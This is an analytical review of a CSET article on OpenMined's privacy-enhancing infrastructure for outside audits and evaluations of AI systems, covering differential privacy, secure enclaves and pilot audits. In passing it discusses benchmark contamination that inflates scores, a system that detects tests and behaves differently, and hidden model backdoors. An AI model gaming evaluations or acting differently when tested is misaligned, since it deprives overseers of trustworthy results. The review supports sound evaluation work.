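# Beers and Toner on OpenMined's infrastructure for external scrutiny of AI systems

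## What the paper claims and how the technology works

External scrutiny of an AI system is study by people who do not work for its owner, such as academics, civil society groups, government institutes or hired auditors. Most of them need something only the owner holds, such as the model or the records of what it showed to users. Owners often refuse access, usually citing user privacy, security and intellectual property. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let someone compute an answer from data without seeing the data. An owner might use them to answer an outsider's question while keeping everything else private.

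Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner made the case for OpenMined's approach in February 2025, in "Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies". Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their short article explains OpenMined's software, recounts two cases in which outsiders used it, and draws conclusions for policy. It contains no new measurements.

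OpenMined is a nonprofit founded in 2017. It maintains PySyft, an open-source Python library that sends a researcher's code to another party's data and returns only approved results. More than 400 people have contributed to PySyft, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Beers and Toner assume that any approach to AI governance should include independent scrutiny. Outside researchers have struggled to get access, and Beers and Toner accept that companies have legitimate worries about privacy, security and intellectual property. They argue that OpenMined's infrastructure addresses those worries, using the two cases as evidence. Companies can therefore no longer treat them as conclusive reasons to refuse access, and interested policymakers can concentrate on giving researchers legal powers.

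The word "conclusive" limits the paper's claim. A company may still have reasons to hesitate over a particular request, but the paper argues that those reasons no longer settle the matter by themselves. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an OpenMined case study on the UK government's website, makes a stronger claim that is much harder to defend, namely that the three concerns are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

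Beers and Toner were also close to their subject. Toner directed the CSET programme described in CSET's *Foundational Research Grants*, which lists OpenMined as a grantee for work on the first of the two cases. Beers worked on the same team, according to the CSET staff profile *Kendrea Beers*. They were therefore writing about a project that their own programme had funded. That doesn't make their account wrong, but the primary reports deserve a separate look.

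### Why owners refuse

Without privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), an owner has roughly three ways to give an outside researcher access: hand over a copy, bring the researcher on site, or build an interface that answers certain requests.

A copy is the most useful option for the researcher but the most alarming for the owner, who can then control what happens to it only through contracts and lawsuits. For this reason, OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* rules out open release for most production systems, even to recipients who sign confidentiality agreements. The owner might be protecting a social media platform's log of what millions of people watched, or a large model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025), a position paper, puts the cost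 of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. It also cites national security and misuse as reasons to guard the weights, perhaps even from some of the owner's staff.

On-site access keeps the material in the building, as at the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. There, a researcher with "special sworn status" enters without electronics, writes an analysis at a secure computer and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the project, runs the code and sends the researcher the output. With on-site access, the material's owner has to vet and host every visitor, and the visitor may see a lot of material unrelated to the research question.

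The third route is an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that outside software can send to a system. An API is cheap to run for many researchers at once and exposes little of the system.

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits* also describes the drawbacks of each route for the researcher. Someone with a copy of a model may need a lot of computing power and engineering time to get it running, and the owner may meanwhile change the production system, so that the audit describes a model no longer in use. Someone on site works under the owner's policies and with the owner's resources, and only some people can be there when required. With an API, the owner decides which questions researchers can ask. It can decline to add others on the grounds that doing so would cost too much, which also gives it a way to avoid unwelcome questions.

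OpenMined attributes the problem to collateral leakage, where the owner has to reveal many other facts to give a researcher the one they want. In its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), OpenMined compares this to searching every bag at a venue for drugs when a trained dog could check for drugs and nothing else. If the leakage stops, the owner can decide whether it is willing to have a question answered without having to trust the researcher with its data.

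### How a PySyft audit runs

In a hypothetical case, a researcher wants to know how many new accounts on a video platform were recommended a gambling video in their first week. The platform has a log that contains the answer. Each row records one video shown, with the account number, sign-up date, time, category, and whether the video came from the recommender or from a search.

1. The platform starts a PySyft server on its own cloud infrastructure and loads the real log. Alongside it goes mock data, a second log with the same columns and the same types of entry but invented values.
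2. The researcher registers, logs in from anywhere and downloads the mock log.
3. Using ordinary Python tools, the researcher writes code that picks out recommended gambling videos in each account's first seven days and counts the accounts. A trial run on the mock log shows whether the code works. The number it produces means nothing.
4. The researcher submits the code, tied to that one dataset, with a description of the project.
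5. Staff at the platform read the code and try it on the mock log. They might object that it also prints account numbers, and the two sides then revise it, by email or in a call.
6. Once the platform approves, the code runs on the real log, inside the platform's own systems.
7. The researcher downloads the count. The log stays where it was.

The advantage over an API is that the researcher writes the question. The platform does not have to anticipate the question or build anything to answer it, though someone there has to read the code.

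The owner keeps a great deal of control. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the submitted function on the real data, looks at the answer, and then accepts the request by depositing that answer for the researcher to collect. An owner who disliked the answer could withhold it, since the software makes it easy and safe to approve a request but doesn't require it. Mock data can also hide problems in the real data. If the real log labels half its gambling videos as sport, an invented log with tidy labels won't show this, and the researcher has to learn it by asking.

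### The five technologies

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, OpenMined's summary of the article, names five technologies: secure multi-party computation, zero-knowledge proofs, federated learning, differential privacy and secure enclaves.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without seeing each other's inputs. It relies on cryptography and needs no special hardware, but the parties' computers have to exchange a large volume of messages.

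A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drinker who proves to a barman that they are old enough without showing their date of birth, name or address.

Federated learning trains one model on many datasets without moving them. Each holder trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. PySyft began as a tool for federated learning, and its current workflow still moves the computation to the data.

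The audits of social media platforms used differential privacy, and the trial model evaluation used a secure enclave.

### Differential privacy

The gambling count names nobody, but it can still reveal what one person saw. Suppose the researcher asks for it twice, the second time leaving out a neighbour's account. If the answer drops by one, the researcher knows what the neighbour saw. An attacker who gets accurate enough answers to enough counting questions can even rebuild almost the whole database, according to an earlier result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) recount in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

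Differential privacy is a defence that adds random noise to the answers. Dwork and her co-authors, who published the first version of their paper in 2006, define it as follows. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes one extra person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

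Any given answer would have been nearly as likely if a particular person had never been in the data. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by about 10%, and at ε = 0.5 by a factor of 1.65. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, so the guarantee is weak.

How much noise does this take? That depends on the sensitivity of the question, the most that one person's data can change the true answer. Dwork and her co-authors prove that it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharp symmetrical peak around zero, with

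scale = sensitivity / ε.

The scale is also the average size of the noise. *Counting Queries*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a count of people has a sensitivity of 1 because adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. With ε = 0.5, the noise therefore has a scale of 2, and the published figure is within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. That error is negligible in a count of a million, but a count of 5 could easily be published as 2 or 8, and occasionally as a negative number.

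NIST considers this the intended behaviour, since a question about a single individual should return a useless answer. But it still hinders some research. OpenMined concedes in its Senate statement that differential privacy works poorly on platforms with very few users, but says the most influential systems have immense numbers of them. Even a huge platform contains small groups, though, and someone studying who gets recommended violent extremist videos may well be asking about one.

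The amount of noise also depends on what is counted. If the researcher counts gambling videos shown instead of accounts, one heavy user might have been shown 300 of them. The sensitivity is then 300, and at ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 600.

Without a limit, a researcher could ask the same question a thousand times and average the answers to remove most of the noise. The privacy budget prevents this by capping the total ε across all answers. Privacy losses add up, so ten queries at ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 1 (ten factors of e^0.1 multiply to e^1). Each of those ten counts has noise of scale 10, whereas a single count that used the whole budget would have noise of scale 1. Once the budget is used up, the software blocks further queries.

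Mathematics alone cannot determine what the privacy budget should be. The guidelines on differential privacy that NIST finalised in 2025 give no general rule for trading privacy against usefulness, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, says users must decide case by case. In the platform audits, the data owners set the budget, which gave them a second way, besides approving the code, to limit how much anyone could find out.

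Differential privacy also addresses only one of the three concerns that Beers and Toner list. It hides information about individuals while revealing facts about the group, which is what a researcher wants. But a trade secret is often a fact about the group. For example, a company may not want its rivals to know what share of viewing comes from recommendations, and noise calibrated to hide one user will not conceal that figure. An employee has to protect that kind of secret by reviewing the code and rejecting it if it would reveal the secret.

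### Secure enclaves and attestation

The workflow so far works when only the owner has secrets, and the code runs on the owner's machine. Somebody has to supply a neutral machine when an evaluator wants to keep unpublished test questions from the model's owner, or when a study needs data from two organisations that distrust each other, such as a platform's logs and a hospital's records.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The manufacturer burns a private key into the chip. Anyone can encrypt data with the matching public key, but only that chip can decrypt it.

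Besides keeping the operator out, the parties need to know what the program inside the enclave will do, because an enclave would securely run even a program that posts the model's weights on the internet. Remote attestation addresses this by giving each party a signed proof of which software the enclave is running, which the party can check remotely. The proof uses hashes, short fingerprints of the software that change if anyone alters a single character.

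Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the proof as a chain that starts in the hardware. The chip's key signs for the integrity of each layer of the system in turn: the root, the firmware that starts the machine, the virtual machine, and the application. A verification service, such as Microsoft's or NVIDIA's, checks the signatures, and each party compares the values with the ones it expects. If they match, the parties send in their encrypted data. If someone has replaced the approved application with an altered one, its fingerprint will be different and the parties can withhold their data.

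The parties do not have to trust the company that hosts the machine, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the verification service. Researchers have broken manufacturers' earlier enclaves, for instance with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Attestation only identifies the program, so someone on each side still has to read the code and decide whether it is safe.

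### Structured transparency

These tools share an idea, structured transparency, that is older than the applications to AI. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, say that a system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot does this with paper by letting everyone learn the totals without revealing how any individual voted.

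They blame the usual failures on a few recurring problems. Whoever receives a copy of some information controls that copy. Information also comes in bundles, so showing a driver's licence to prove your age also reveals your address. A trusted intermediary can help with both problems, but then somebody has to oversee the intermediary. Bluemke and colleagues add that a holder can edit information before passing it on without the recipient being able to tell.

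The framework addresses these problems with five properties, which make a good checklist for the gambling audit. Input privacy, which PySyft provides, means that the researcher can compute on the log without seeing it. Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to a person, and the noise is meant to ensure this. Flow governance means that those with a stake control how the information is used; here the platform does, through its power of approval. Input verification would assure the researcher that the log is real. Output verification would show that the answer came from the submitted code.

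In its simplest form, PySyft does not supply either kind of verification, as OpenMined openly acknowledges. OpenMined describes five setups of increasing complexity. In the first, the external researcher never sees the data and has to trust that the owner has not faked or swapped it. Tampering would become very difficult only by the fifth. The basic version therefore protects the owner and its users well but does much less for a researcher who suspects the owner. For scrutiny of companies that the public already distrusts, this seems a more serious gap than any on the privacy side.

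### What the two cases can support

Beers and Toner give two cases as evidence that the infrastructure works in practice. In 2023, external researchers used it to query real recommendation logs at LinkedIn and Dailymotion for the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed an evaluation inside an enclave, using the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for secret material. The method was not tested on a company's proprietary model until after the article, when Google tried it on a Gemini model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In the rest of the article, Beers and Toner use the two cases to argue for what policymakers should do.

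## The audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion on real platform data

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A New Zealand government report later found that content he saw online had helped radicalise him. Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call. Its members promised, among other things, to review whether algorithms steer people towards terrorist and violent extremist content.

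Few people outside the platforms could study those algorithms. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft therefore announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes (CCIAO), under which OpenMined would build tools for outside researchers. The project would cost about US$1.5 million and take about nine months, according to the launch announcement reproduced in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). New Zealand's share was NZ$917,000, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022). Microsoft pledged US$500,000 in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022). New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), pointed out that Facebook and Google were missing.

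OpenMined was to build the software and test it on synthetic data, and trusted partners would then try it on real data. The partners hoped that researchers would later use it to study radicalisation and the spread of extremist content between platforms. The first phase was meant only to test whether this kind of access was workable.

### What became of Twitter's part

Twitter was to provide the first real test. Its machine learning ethics team had published a study in 2021 of how the platform's algorithm amplified political content, and outside partners were going to replicate it using OpenMined's software. It would have been a good test because the partners could have compared their results with the published ones. OpenMined was suitably cautious, and its *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* described its central idea as something it was still testing.

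Elon Musk took over Twitter a few weeks after the launch. The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* reported that one of the first people he fired was Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had welcomed the initiative on Twitter's behalf. He also cut the ethics team in the mass layoffs, according to Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)*. An article in The Conversation said that everyone the New Zealand government had planned to work with at Twitter was gone, and that the work was unlikely to happen.

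Beers and Toner mention "similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn" alongside the one with Dailymotion, a French video platform. Twitter collaborated on the plans, but OpenMined's case study on the UK government website lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and the later accounts of the audits give no Twitter results. The audits therefore seem to have covered only two platforms. Microsoft, one of the project's funders, owns LinkedIn.

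### Two companies, two sets of rules

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after the launch. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the technical report, *AI Transparency in Practice*, in October 2024. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) also describes the audits and gives many of the numbers. Four researchers, three in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, sent their code to the two companies and never saw an individual user's record.

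LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data available. According to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source differential privacy software, each row represented the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Dailymotion provided 10 million video recommendation records, along with an internal "suggestiveness score" that combined signals of violence and sexual content.

To protect its data, LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's software, within a privacy budget that LinkedIn's data managers set. Dailymotion's data governance team instead reviewed each query by hand and decided whether to approve it.

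Accounts of the Dailymotion arrangement conflict. The case study on the UK government website describes differential privacy, with an automatically enforced budget, as if it covered all the queries. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, although they also call one of the Dailymotion statistics "differentially private". The researchers may have added noise to that calculation without Dailymotion requiring it. Wagh and colleagues' account is more specific, and it fits OpenDP's, which mentions a differential privacy requirement only at LinkedIn.

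If that is right, Dailymotion's users relied on employees to notice a query that might expose someone. This was probably adequate when four researchers were requesting totals about videos, but it would be much harder to sustain with hundreds.

The 2025 retelling also makes the audits sound more elaborate than they were. Wagh and colleagues present them as a demonstration of Private Map-Secure Reduce, a newer design in which many data holders run a calculation locally and cryptography combines their answers without revealing any single one. But in both audits a single machine handled the combining step, because access controls plus either noise or manual approval seemed to be enough protection. The audits tested remote code running on one company's data at a time and did not combine the two companies' records. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private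 Auditing*, the technical report left the spread of content between platforms for future work.

### How unequal the recommendations were

The researchers measured how evenly each algorithm spread its recommendations, using the Gini coefficient. For n items with values x₁ to xₙ and mean μ, the formula is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2n²μ).

Suppose four videos share 100 recommendations. If each gets 25, all the differences are zero and so is G. If they get 10, 20, 30 and 40, the differences between the six pairs add up to 100. Counting each pair in both directions makes 200, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 = 800 gives a G of 0.25. If two videos get nothing and the others get 15 and 85, G is 0.675. With a large number of videos, G approaches 1 when one video gets all the recommendations.

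Wagh and colleagues report these results:

| Platform and algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm A (the main one) | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

Some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.68 would probably exist whatever algorithms the companies used, because the two products are very different. A LinkedIn post goes largely to people connected with its author, while a video site can recommend the same hit to everyone. LinkedIn's log also contained only the first post in each session. OpenMined's summary of the technical report nevertheless describes the comparison between the platforms as one of "recommendation fairness".

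Comparing two algorithms on the same platform avoids some of this. LinkedIn's AI ranker scored only 0.03 higher than its traditional one, and the two ranges overlap, so the choice of ranker seems to have made little difference to concentration. The gap between Dailymotion's algorithms is far larger, but algorithm B handled a narrower selection of videos. Unless Dailymotion assigned the algorithms at random, the gap could come from the videos or from where on the site each algorithm operated.

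The figures for Dailymotion's main algorithm also look odd. If a tenth of the videos get 75% of the recommendations, the Gini coefficient has to be at least 0.65, even if recommendations are spread evenly within the top tenth and within the rest. The reported 0.68 is barely above that minimum. The other 90% of videos must therefore have received fairly similar numbers of recommendations, whereas popularity online is usually much more uneven. Noise might explain this, or the researchers might have left out videos that the algorithm rarely recommended. Checking this would require the underlying counts.

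### Suggestive videos on Dailymotion

Beers and Toner report one finding from the audits, that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. Wagh and colleagues add that algorithm A, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5.

These statements are compatible because an algorithm can recommend some highly suggestive videos without recommending them disproportionately. If they make up 10% of both the catalogue and the recommendations, the algorithm covers the full range without amplifying them.

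The extra detail makes it important to know how the researchers calculated the finding. Suppose again that 10% of the catalogue is highly suggestive, and that algorithm A gives such videos 13% of its recommendations, which is 30% more than their share. Because the other algorithms recommend none, the figure for the whole site is 0.77 × 13%, or almost exactly 10%. A site-wide average would look proportionate even though most viewers were getting an algorithm that favoured suggestive videos. These numbers are invented, and the researchers may well have examined each algorithm separately. But Beers and Toner's one-sentence version doesn't rule the problem out, and it gives neither the size of the effect nor the baseline.

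The suggestiveness score was also Dailymotion's own. If it misclassified some violent videos as harmless, the audit would have made the same error. Wagh and colleagues suggest that Dailymotion deliberately kept suggestive videos away from algorithms B and C, for brand safety or to comply with regulations. This is plausible, but the logs alone can't show why the company did it.

### Industries on LinkedIn

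At LinkedIn, the researchers compared the industries represented in posts with US employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Technology, finance and law appeared two to three times as often as their share of US jobs would predict, while service and government work appeared less often. Wagh and colleagues say this shows their system can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases".

Comparing an occupation's share of the feed with its share of US jobs doesn't show that LinkedIn's algorithm is biased, because the comparison mixes the algorithm's effect with the make-up of LinkedIn's users. If software workers held 5% of US jobs but wrote 12% of the posts on LinkedIn, a feed that picked posts at random would show them at 2.4 times their share of employment. Wagh and colleagues describe the same result as a skew in "platform participation", which is a better description.

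To isolate the algorithm's effect, a researcher would need to compare the posts it put first with the other posts it could have chosen, which a log of top-ranked posts does not contain. Alternatively, LinkedIn could randomly assign users to one of two rankers and compare the industries each group saw.

The researchers also asked how the choice of algorithm affected the job advertisements people saw. The answer would have been more useful to anyone worried about discrimination, since the features they extracted included educational attainment as well as industry. Wagh and colleagues give far less detail about this question than about the industry comparison.

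### When the mock data misled

According to Wagh and colleagues, the researchers could not have run their LinkedIn queries successfully without mock data, but it also misled them. The mock dataset was smaller than the real one, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the production data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems on the production data, and the researchers had to make a series of further requests to learn what the real data looked like.

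When there is a privacy budget, a researcher may use up part of it discovering that the mock data was wrong.

Outliers are a particular problem for differential privacy, because analysts often cap each person's contribution to limit the noise. Suppose nobody in the mock log views more than 20 posts a week, so the researcher sets the cap at 20. If some real users view 500, the cap discards most of their activity and the result is too low. Raising the cap to 500 preserves their activity but requires 25 times as much noise.

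A company could make its mock data more realistic, for example by copying the spread of the real values. That would reveal more about the real data, so the company would have to decide how realistic to make it. It might make sense to use a small part of the privacy budget first to publish noisy ranges and totals, so that researchers could design their code around them.

### Access costs and radicalisation

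The pilot showed that outsiders could write their own questions, run them on about 80 million production records at two companies, and get answers without receiving the records. Beers and Toner call the work at Dailymotion the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for external research on social media platforms.

They also say that it "precluded the need for extensive legal review", making the process much less onerous for both sides. OpenMined goes further in its summary of the technical report, saying that the approach removed researchers' legal liability because they never saw the underlying data. The case study on the UK government website lists lower access costs among the things the project demonstrated. None of these accounts gives hours of legal work, fees or a comparison with an ordinary data-sharing agreement. The saving is plausible, because a contract about a few approved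 totals should be simpler than one about a copy of the logs. But someone would have to measure it, including the time company staff spend preparing mock data and reading code.

The audits contributed very little on the question that prompted them. A suggestiveness score is a poor proxy for terrorist content, and LinkedIn is an unlikely place to look for it. More importantly, a log of recommendations records only what people were offered, so it can't show whether their beliefs changed. To study radicalisation, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, probably across several platforms. To show that an algorithm caused a change, they would also have to compare those people with similar people who had not received its recommendations. Researchers could in principle use PySyft to run the code for such a study, but the companies would first have to collect suitable data.

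### Who the auditors were

OpenMined calls the researchers independent and external. They were external in the sense that matters for scrutinizing LinkedIn and Dailymotion, since there is no sign that any of them worked for either company. This does not show that they were independent of OpenMined.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* lists OpenMined affiliations for all four people who wrote the technical report, presumably the same four researchers. But it dates from 2025, two years after the audits, so it doesn't establish that they worked at OpenMined at the time. Earlier publications connect two of them to OpenMined. Bandy co-wrote its guide to auditing someone else's AI model, published in June 2023, five months before the first phase ended. Buckley co-wrote its account of the secure enclave trial, published in November 2024, a month after the technical report. For Chen and Bhatia, the 2025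 affiliation is the only evidence, and they may have joined later.

These ties give little reason to doubt the figures about Dailymotion's videos, but they matter more for the claim that outside researchers can readily use the software, because people close to the developers know whom to ask when something breaks. The case study on the UK government website also says PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. A more convincing test would give the software to researchers with no connection to OpenMined, ideally including some who expected it to fail, and record how far they got.

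A second phase might have provided that test. According to OpenMined, the AI Action Summit in Paris showcased the project in February 2025 as one of 50 chosen from 770 submissions. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) then still described a global research network as something participants "would like" to build in future phases. When Wagh and colleagues wrote about the audits that November, they still reported only the 2023 results from LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

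OpenMined has also applied its software outside AI audits. Beers and Toner mention joint analyses by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy, and a beta programme for researchers who want Reddit data in bulk.

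## The trial evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

In the LinkedIn and Dailymotion projects, only the companies had secrets to protect, and the researchers sent the companies their full code. When someone tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, the test questions may be as sensitive as the model. In 2024 OpenMined tried out a way to protect both. Its partners were Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. OpenMined says it had already been a technical partner of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

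### Secrets on both sides

An evaluator has several reasons to hide its questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that questions about topics like cyberattacks may contain harmful information. A model's owner that sees the questions might also train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model would then score well without being more capable or safer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite evidence that leaked questions inflate scores more when the model is larger and when more material has leaked.

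Evaluators usually test a company's model through its API, so every question passes through the company's computers. Some developers offer not to keep a record of the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of this concern, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

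Even the method of a test can be worth hiding. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the car behaved. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Let P_M be the information that the model owner M wants to hide from the evaluator E, and let R_E be the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

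P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅.

The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to hide:

P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

(Their explanation in words swaps the two parties at one point, but the symbols are right.)

The first overlap includes the model's architecture, or internal structure. An evaluator would like to know it to understand why the model behaves as it does, and competitors would like to know it too. The second overlap includes the evaluator's questions. The owner has little use for the questions themselves but wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the simplest way to find out is to watch, which reveals the questions.

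A secure enclave, which even the machine's operator cannot see into, reduces what each side needs to know. The evaluator doesn't need the model's weights to get its answers, and the model's owner can approve the code without reading the questions.

Some people think owners should see more of what evaluators do. After the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, now called METR, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the team's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the owner could give the evaluator more information instead, which would protect the evaluator's independence, though the evaluator would have to rediscover some things the owner already knows. Secrecy seems most useful when an evaluator wants to reuse a fixed set of questions. It matters less in an open-ended search for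 problems, where the owner's knowledge of the model could save weeks.

### How the trial ran

The trial used three machines, according to a 2024 report by Trask and colleagues. Anthropic and UK AISI each ran a PySyft server on its own infrastructure, holding its asset and a mock version of that asset. The third machine, an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, combined a protected AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection. The two organisations had to change their firewall rules so the machines could communicate.

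As in the platform audits, a researcher wrote code using the mock versions and submitted it for approval. Here the researcher could come from either organisation, and the code came with policies on its permitted inputs and outputs and how it would run. Staff at both organisations read the code, and either organisation could reject it. They could also check the enclave's attestation, the signed proof of which software it was running, through services operated by Microsoft and NVIDIA.

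Once both sides had approved the job, the researcher started it. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the result only to the researcher, then deleted what remained and shut down. A shared log let both organisations check every action afterwards.

The evaluator had more power in this trial than in the audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, where only the companies could refuse a query. The evaluator could bring its own inputs, keep them hidden from the model's owner, and veto any use of them.

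### GPT-2 and five questions

The trial used public stand-ins for secret material. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the five questions came from a biology dataset called CAMEL. Beers and Toner disclose this, but they still title the case study "Evaluating Frontier Models with the UK AI Safety Institute" and conclude that a government and a company can jointly govern evaluations of frontier models.

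An evaluator can learn almost nothing about what a model can do from five questions. If GPT-2 had answered all five correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 48% to 100%, because a model that gets only 48% of such questions right would still answer all five correctly about one time in 40 (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). With 500 questions and a score of 90%, the margin of error would be under three percentage points. Trask and colleagues report no score, which is reasonable because they were testing a procedure.

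The trial tested the procedure under easy conditions. Anthropic was approving code to run on GPT-2, and UK AISI was using five public biology questions, so neither had to worry about exposing secrets. A security team reviewing the same code for an unreleased model might take weeks, or refuse. OpenMined acknowledged in 2026 that the trial "did not accomplish the central milestone", which was for two organisations to use the procedure to protect their real secrets.

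### Where the time went

The participants, all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write the evaluation together, approve it and run it. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. Beers and Toner say that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. That doesn't strictly contradict the 28-minute figure, but someone who read only the article would greatly overestimate the computing time.

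Trask and colleagues regard the 71 seconds as an engineering matter. Their finding is that people spent the other 27 minutes agreeing on what to run. Participants said the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and asked for something like the padlock browsers use to show that a connection is secure.

Before the trial, an OpenMined designer had reached a similar view after interviews and workshops with AI labs, NGOs, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. According to *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, the designer's account of this work, collaborations struggled even when the enclave's protections worked as intended, because people found the guarantees hard to interpret and the rules unclear. The designer's prototypes included a page where each party could read about a proposed computation and vote on it.

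The 28 minutes also exclude the work before the call. Trask and colleagues list the time each organisation needed for internal approval as one of their measures of the method, but they publish no figure for it. That figure would probably matter more to a company deciding whether to take part than any of the times they did publish.

### Research that was still open

Beers and Toner write that handling the largest models will take significant engineering work, but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". The list of future work that Trask and colleagues published three months earlier doesn't support this.

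One open problem arises when a model is too large for a single chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 of them, while the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, fits easily on one. Chips that share a model have to exchange messages constantly. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but not necessarily their timing, from which an observer might learn how the owner has built or divided the model. Trask and colleagues say that this "must be researched and addressed".

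The trial also let the external researcher see GPT-2's full architecture. This did no harm because the architecture was already public, but Trask and colleagues say it is vital to hide some of these details in a realistic evaluation, and they leave how to do this to future work. A company that keeps its architecture secret is unlikely to accept an evaluation that reveals it.

Bucknall and colleagues note that the architecture was visible and that the test was narrow. It covered only benchmarking, which means putting questions to a model and looking at its answers. Many evaluations do more than this. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe methods that examine a model's internal activity, alter that activity to see how the answers change, or compare the model's safety before and after further training. Some of these methods can find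 hidden backdoors that an evaluator might never trigger by asking questions.

An enclave should suit this work well. PySyft and an enclave could provide roughly what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, the ability to run any process on a model without copying its weights. The trial also placed no restrictions on the Python code a researcher could propose. But deeper tests make it harder to protect the owner, because their results contain more information about the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to the next word can be enough to work out one of its internal dimensions. If an evaluation returned thousands of internal measurements, the staff reviewing it would still have to judge how much someone could reconstruct from them, even with an enclave.

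OpenMined has used PySyft for at least one other kind of evaluation. Its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes working with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, to study a private dataset used to train a language model. This work doesn't show that anyone can safely give an evaluator access to a commercial model's internals.

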